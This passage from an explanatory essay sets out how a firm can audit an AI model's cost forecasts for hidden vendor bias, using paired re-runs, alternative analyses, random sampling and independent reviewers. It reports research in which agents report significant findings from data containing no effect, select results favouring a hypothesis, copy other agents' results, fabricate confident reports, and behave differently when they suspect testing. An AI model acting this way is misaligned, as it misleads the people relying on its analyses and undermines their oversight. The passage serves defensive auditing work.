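Repeated runs can also reveal a nudge in a single forecast, which neither accrual models nor comparisons of many forecasts can do. If the 3% spread comes entirely from random variation between runs, 14 pairs of runs on one job would show whether the vendor's name moves that job's forecast by 2%. A manager could order this test before signing a large contract.

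Re-runs need a baseline, because a model's answer can change after any rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. Without the paraphrase baseline, the first figure would have looked like bias. They then applied this comparison to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, about as many as a 5% false-alarm rate would produce by chance.

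The firm can run the same kind of control by swapping the names of two vendors it has no reason to suspect. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of gender bias in emergency-room triage, includes a similar control that replaces a patient's name with another from the same gender and racial group. It also warns that models can give different answers to an identical prompt even at settings that should remove randomness, so the firm should measure the variation between runs rather than assume it is zero.

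The firm should also compare the forecasts themselves and record the direction of each difference. A 2% nudge reverses only about 6 of 100 decisions, so counting reversed decisions discards most of the information. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on a model's probabilities had much more power than counts of changed answers. Using a test for direction, they also found a small but clear gender bias when models matched people's biographies to occupations, so their method can still detect an effect.

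Real cases may show more bias than invented ones. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) describes 3,000 invented decision cases, each written in an original version and one with irrelevant details swapped. GPT-5.2 changed its decisions more often on further cases built from real criminal records than on the invented ones. A firm with years of past jobs on file can use those as test cases instead of inventing them.

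### What a paired re-run misses

A paired re-run measures only the effect of the detail that changes. If the assistant lowers every forecast by 2% because it leans toward approving projects, both runs contain the reduction and the difference is zero. The re-run also misses a preference for machines that need a particular company's software, because each machine's specification stays with its quote when the names change. The firm has to think of a preference before it can test for it, which is also true when it sorts forecasts by vendor.

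A name can also carry real information, such as a vendor's record of finishing under budget. The firm can reduce this problem by putting past overruns in the file and keeping them with the same quote in both versions. A pair also cannot show which of its two forecasts is wrong, because the assistant may have lowered the favoured vendor's cost or raised the rival's. The firm needs an independent estimate to find out.

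Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This weakens any inference from tests to ordinary use. Models do not necessarily behave better in tests, however. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use.

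### What to look at in each analysis

A reviewer who checks only the final figure can miss a nudge elsewhere in the analysis:

| Part of the analysis | Example of a nudge | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Final figure | A forecast 2% below what the evidence supports | Re-perform it and average the differences |
| Choice of data | Five quotes for one vendor and one for its rival | Count the sources for each vendor |
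| Code | A filter that drops one vendor's worst overrun | Run the code on data with a known answer |
| Omitted alternatives | Six versions calculated, only the lowest reported | Read the log of every version |
| Recommendation | A close result that the assistant calls decisive | Apply a decision rule the firm wrote beforehand |

Alizadeh and colleagues found a case where checking only the estimates would have missed a shift in the conclusions. They had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each analyse the immigration data 20 times, then repeated the exercise with an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18. For Codex, that number rose only from 3 to 5.

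Claude Code stopped stating a standard of proof more often than it openly loosened one, which was rare. Without the instruction, 10 of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring four of six results to be significant, compared with only 2 with the instruction. A firm can prevent this by writing the rule itself. For example, the rule could be to buy the machine with the lower forecast unless the difference is under 3%, in which case a manager must review both. In the hospital-merger experiment, the estimates themselves changed, so the firm has to check both figures and conclusions.

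Omitted alternative analyses are harder to find because the reported one may be correct. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data that contained no effect and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a valid test would do so about 5% of the time. A reviewer who reran the reported code would usually get the same result and approve the analysis.

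Gunsilius and colleagues correct for this by resetting the agent and replaying it on parts of the data. They measure how much the agent's choice of analysis depends on whether the result looks favourable, then adjust the significance test accordingly. The correction works only if the agent chooses in a stable way. A firm could replay an assistant on different sets of past jobs to see whether it keeps the same definition of a comparable job or switches to whichever definition favours a particular vendor.

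For an important decision, the firm could also run the alternative analyses itself. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the choices an analyst could make, a separate agent rates them before anyone has seen a result, and others run the remaining combinations and check the code. They tried it on ten published studies. In two of them, none of the alternative analyses supported the published conclusion with statistical significance. In another, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome, but in 2% of those that used a different definition.

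Gao and Xiao caution that such a result does not make the original study wrong, since some alternatives may deserve little weight. The range would still be useful to the firm. Five choices with two options each give 32 possible forecasts for a job. If the favoured vendor's forecasts usually fall near the bottom of their ranges and other vendors' fall near the middle, the assistant's choices tend to lower the favoured vendor's forecasts, even though each choice is defensible.

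### Which forecasts to check, and at what cost

Monetary-unit sampling, which is more likely to select larger forecasts, is a reasonable start, but the damage from a nudge also depends on how close the competing forecasts are. With the spread assumed earlier, about 11 of the favoured vendor's 100 comparisons will have a margin under 2%. The firm could check all of these and a random tenth of the rest, since a large nudge can turn a clear loss into a clear win. To estimate the average bias across all 100, it must count each forecast from the random tenth ten times, or the close cases will be overrepresented.

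Gao and Xiao's experiment cost $1,558 for 450 agent runs, or about $3.50 each. The 164 human finance teams had put in about 27 years of work, roughly two months per team. If the firm's runs cost the same as Gao and Xiao's and an analyst's forecast costs $600, the methods compare as follows:

| Check | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 14 paired re-runs across different jobs | $100 |
| 14 paired re-runs on each of the 11 close comparisons | $1,100 |
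| An analyst re-performs 60 forecasts | $36,000 |
| An analyst re-performs 260 forecasts | $156,000 |

If the nudge reverses six decisions a year on $1 million jobs, at an average loss of 1%, it costs the firm about $60,000 a year. Paired re-runs are clearly worth the money. Enough re-performance to compare vendors properly would cost more than the nudge, though the firm might still want it for a few very large contracts. Testing all 11 close comparisons separately raises the chance of a false alarm, as testing every vendor did. An unbiased assistant would trigger at least one 43% of the time.

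### Who should do the checking

An assistant's own checks are a poor substitute for an independent reviewer's. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a program in stages, the agents did not notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Their own tests were also weak predictors of the hidden test results. On average, hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's final test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed.

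A separate AI reviewer can do better. In Gao and Xiao's ten assessments, agents that reviewed other agents' code recorded five errors serious enough to invalidate the results and about 40 other major ones. Two of the errors would have produced plausible numbers, and the reviewers caught both before any person checked the work.

The reviewer should not see the assistant's answer before redoing the analysis. In Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 agents, written comments from other agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. After the agents read the five top-rated reports, most estimates based on the same measure moved much closer together, largely because the agents copied what they had read. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. An analyst who starts from the assistant's $980,000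 may also end up near it, and the firm would mistake the agreement for confirmation. Agents also need separate workspaces, because in trial runs without them some found and copied other agents' results.

### Lessons from the accounting frauds

A firm that reviews only forecasts above $100,000, or ignores every difference under 5% as normal disagreement, leaves the kind of gap that HealthSouth's staff exploited. Any tolerance loose enough for honest forecasts to pass would also let the 2% nudge through. The firm should therefore give every forecast some chance of being selected, and should keep the small differences and average them.

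Auditors must now make their checks unpredictable. The firm can do the same by drawing its sample at random after the assistant has finished and changing which details it swaps each quarter. It should draw the sample from its own log of every run, including drafts and abandoned versions. WorldCom's outside auditors had no access to the full ledger, and a firm that samples only the reports an assistant selected for delivery is also working from an incomplete record.

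The reviewer also needs evidence that did not pass through the assistant. In early trials by Bertran and colleagues, some agents wrote confident reports of results they had made up, and others repeated published findings from memory without analysing the data. An assistant's summary of five quotes is no better evidence than the invoices HealthSouth's staff prepared for their auditors. The firm should get the quotes directly from the vendors, and past costs from its own payment records.
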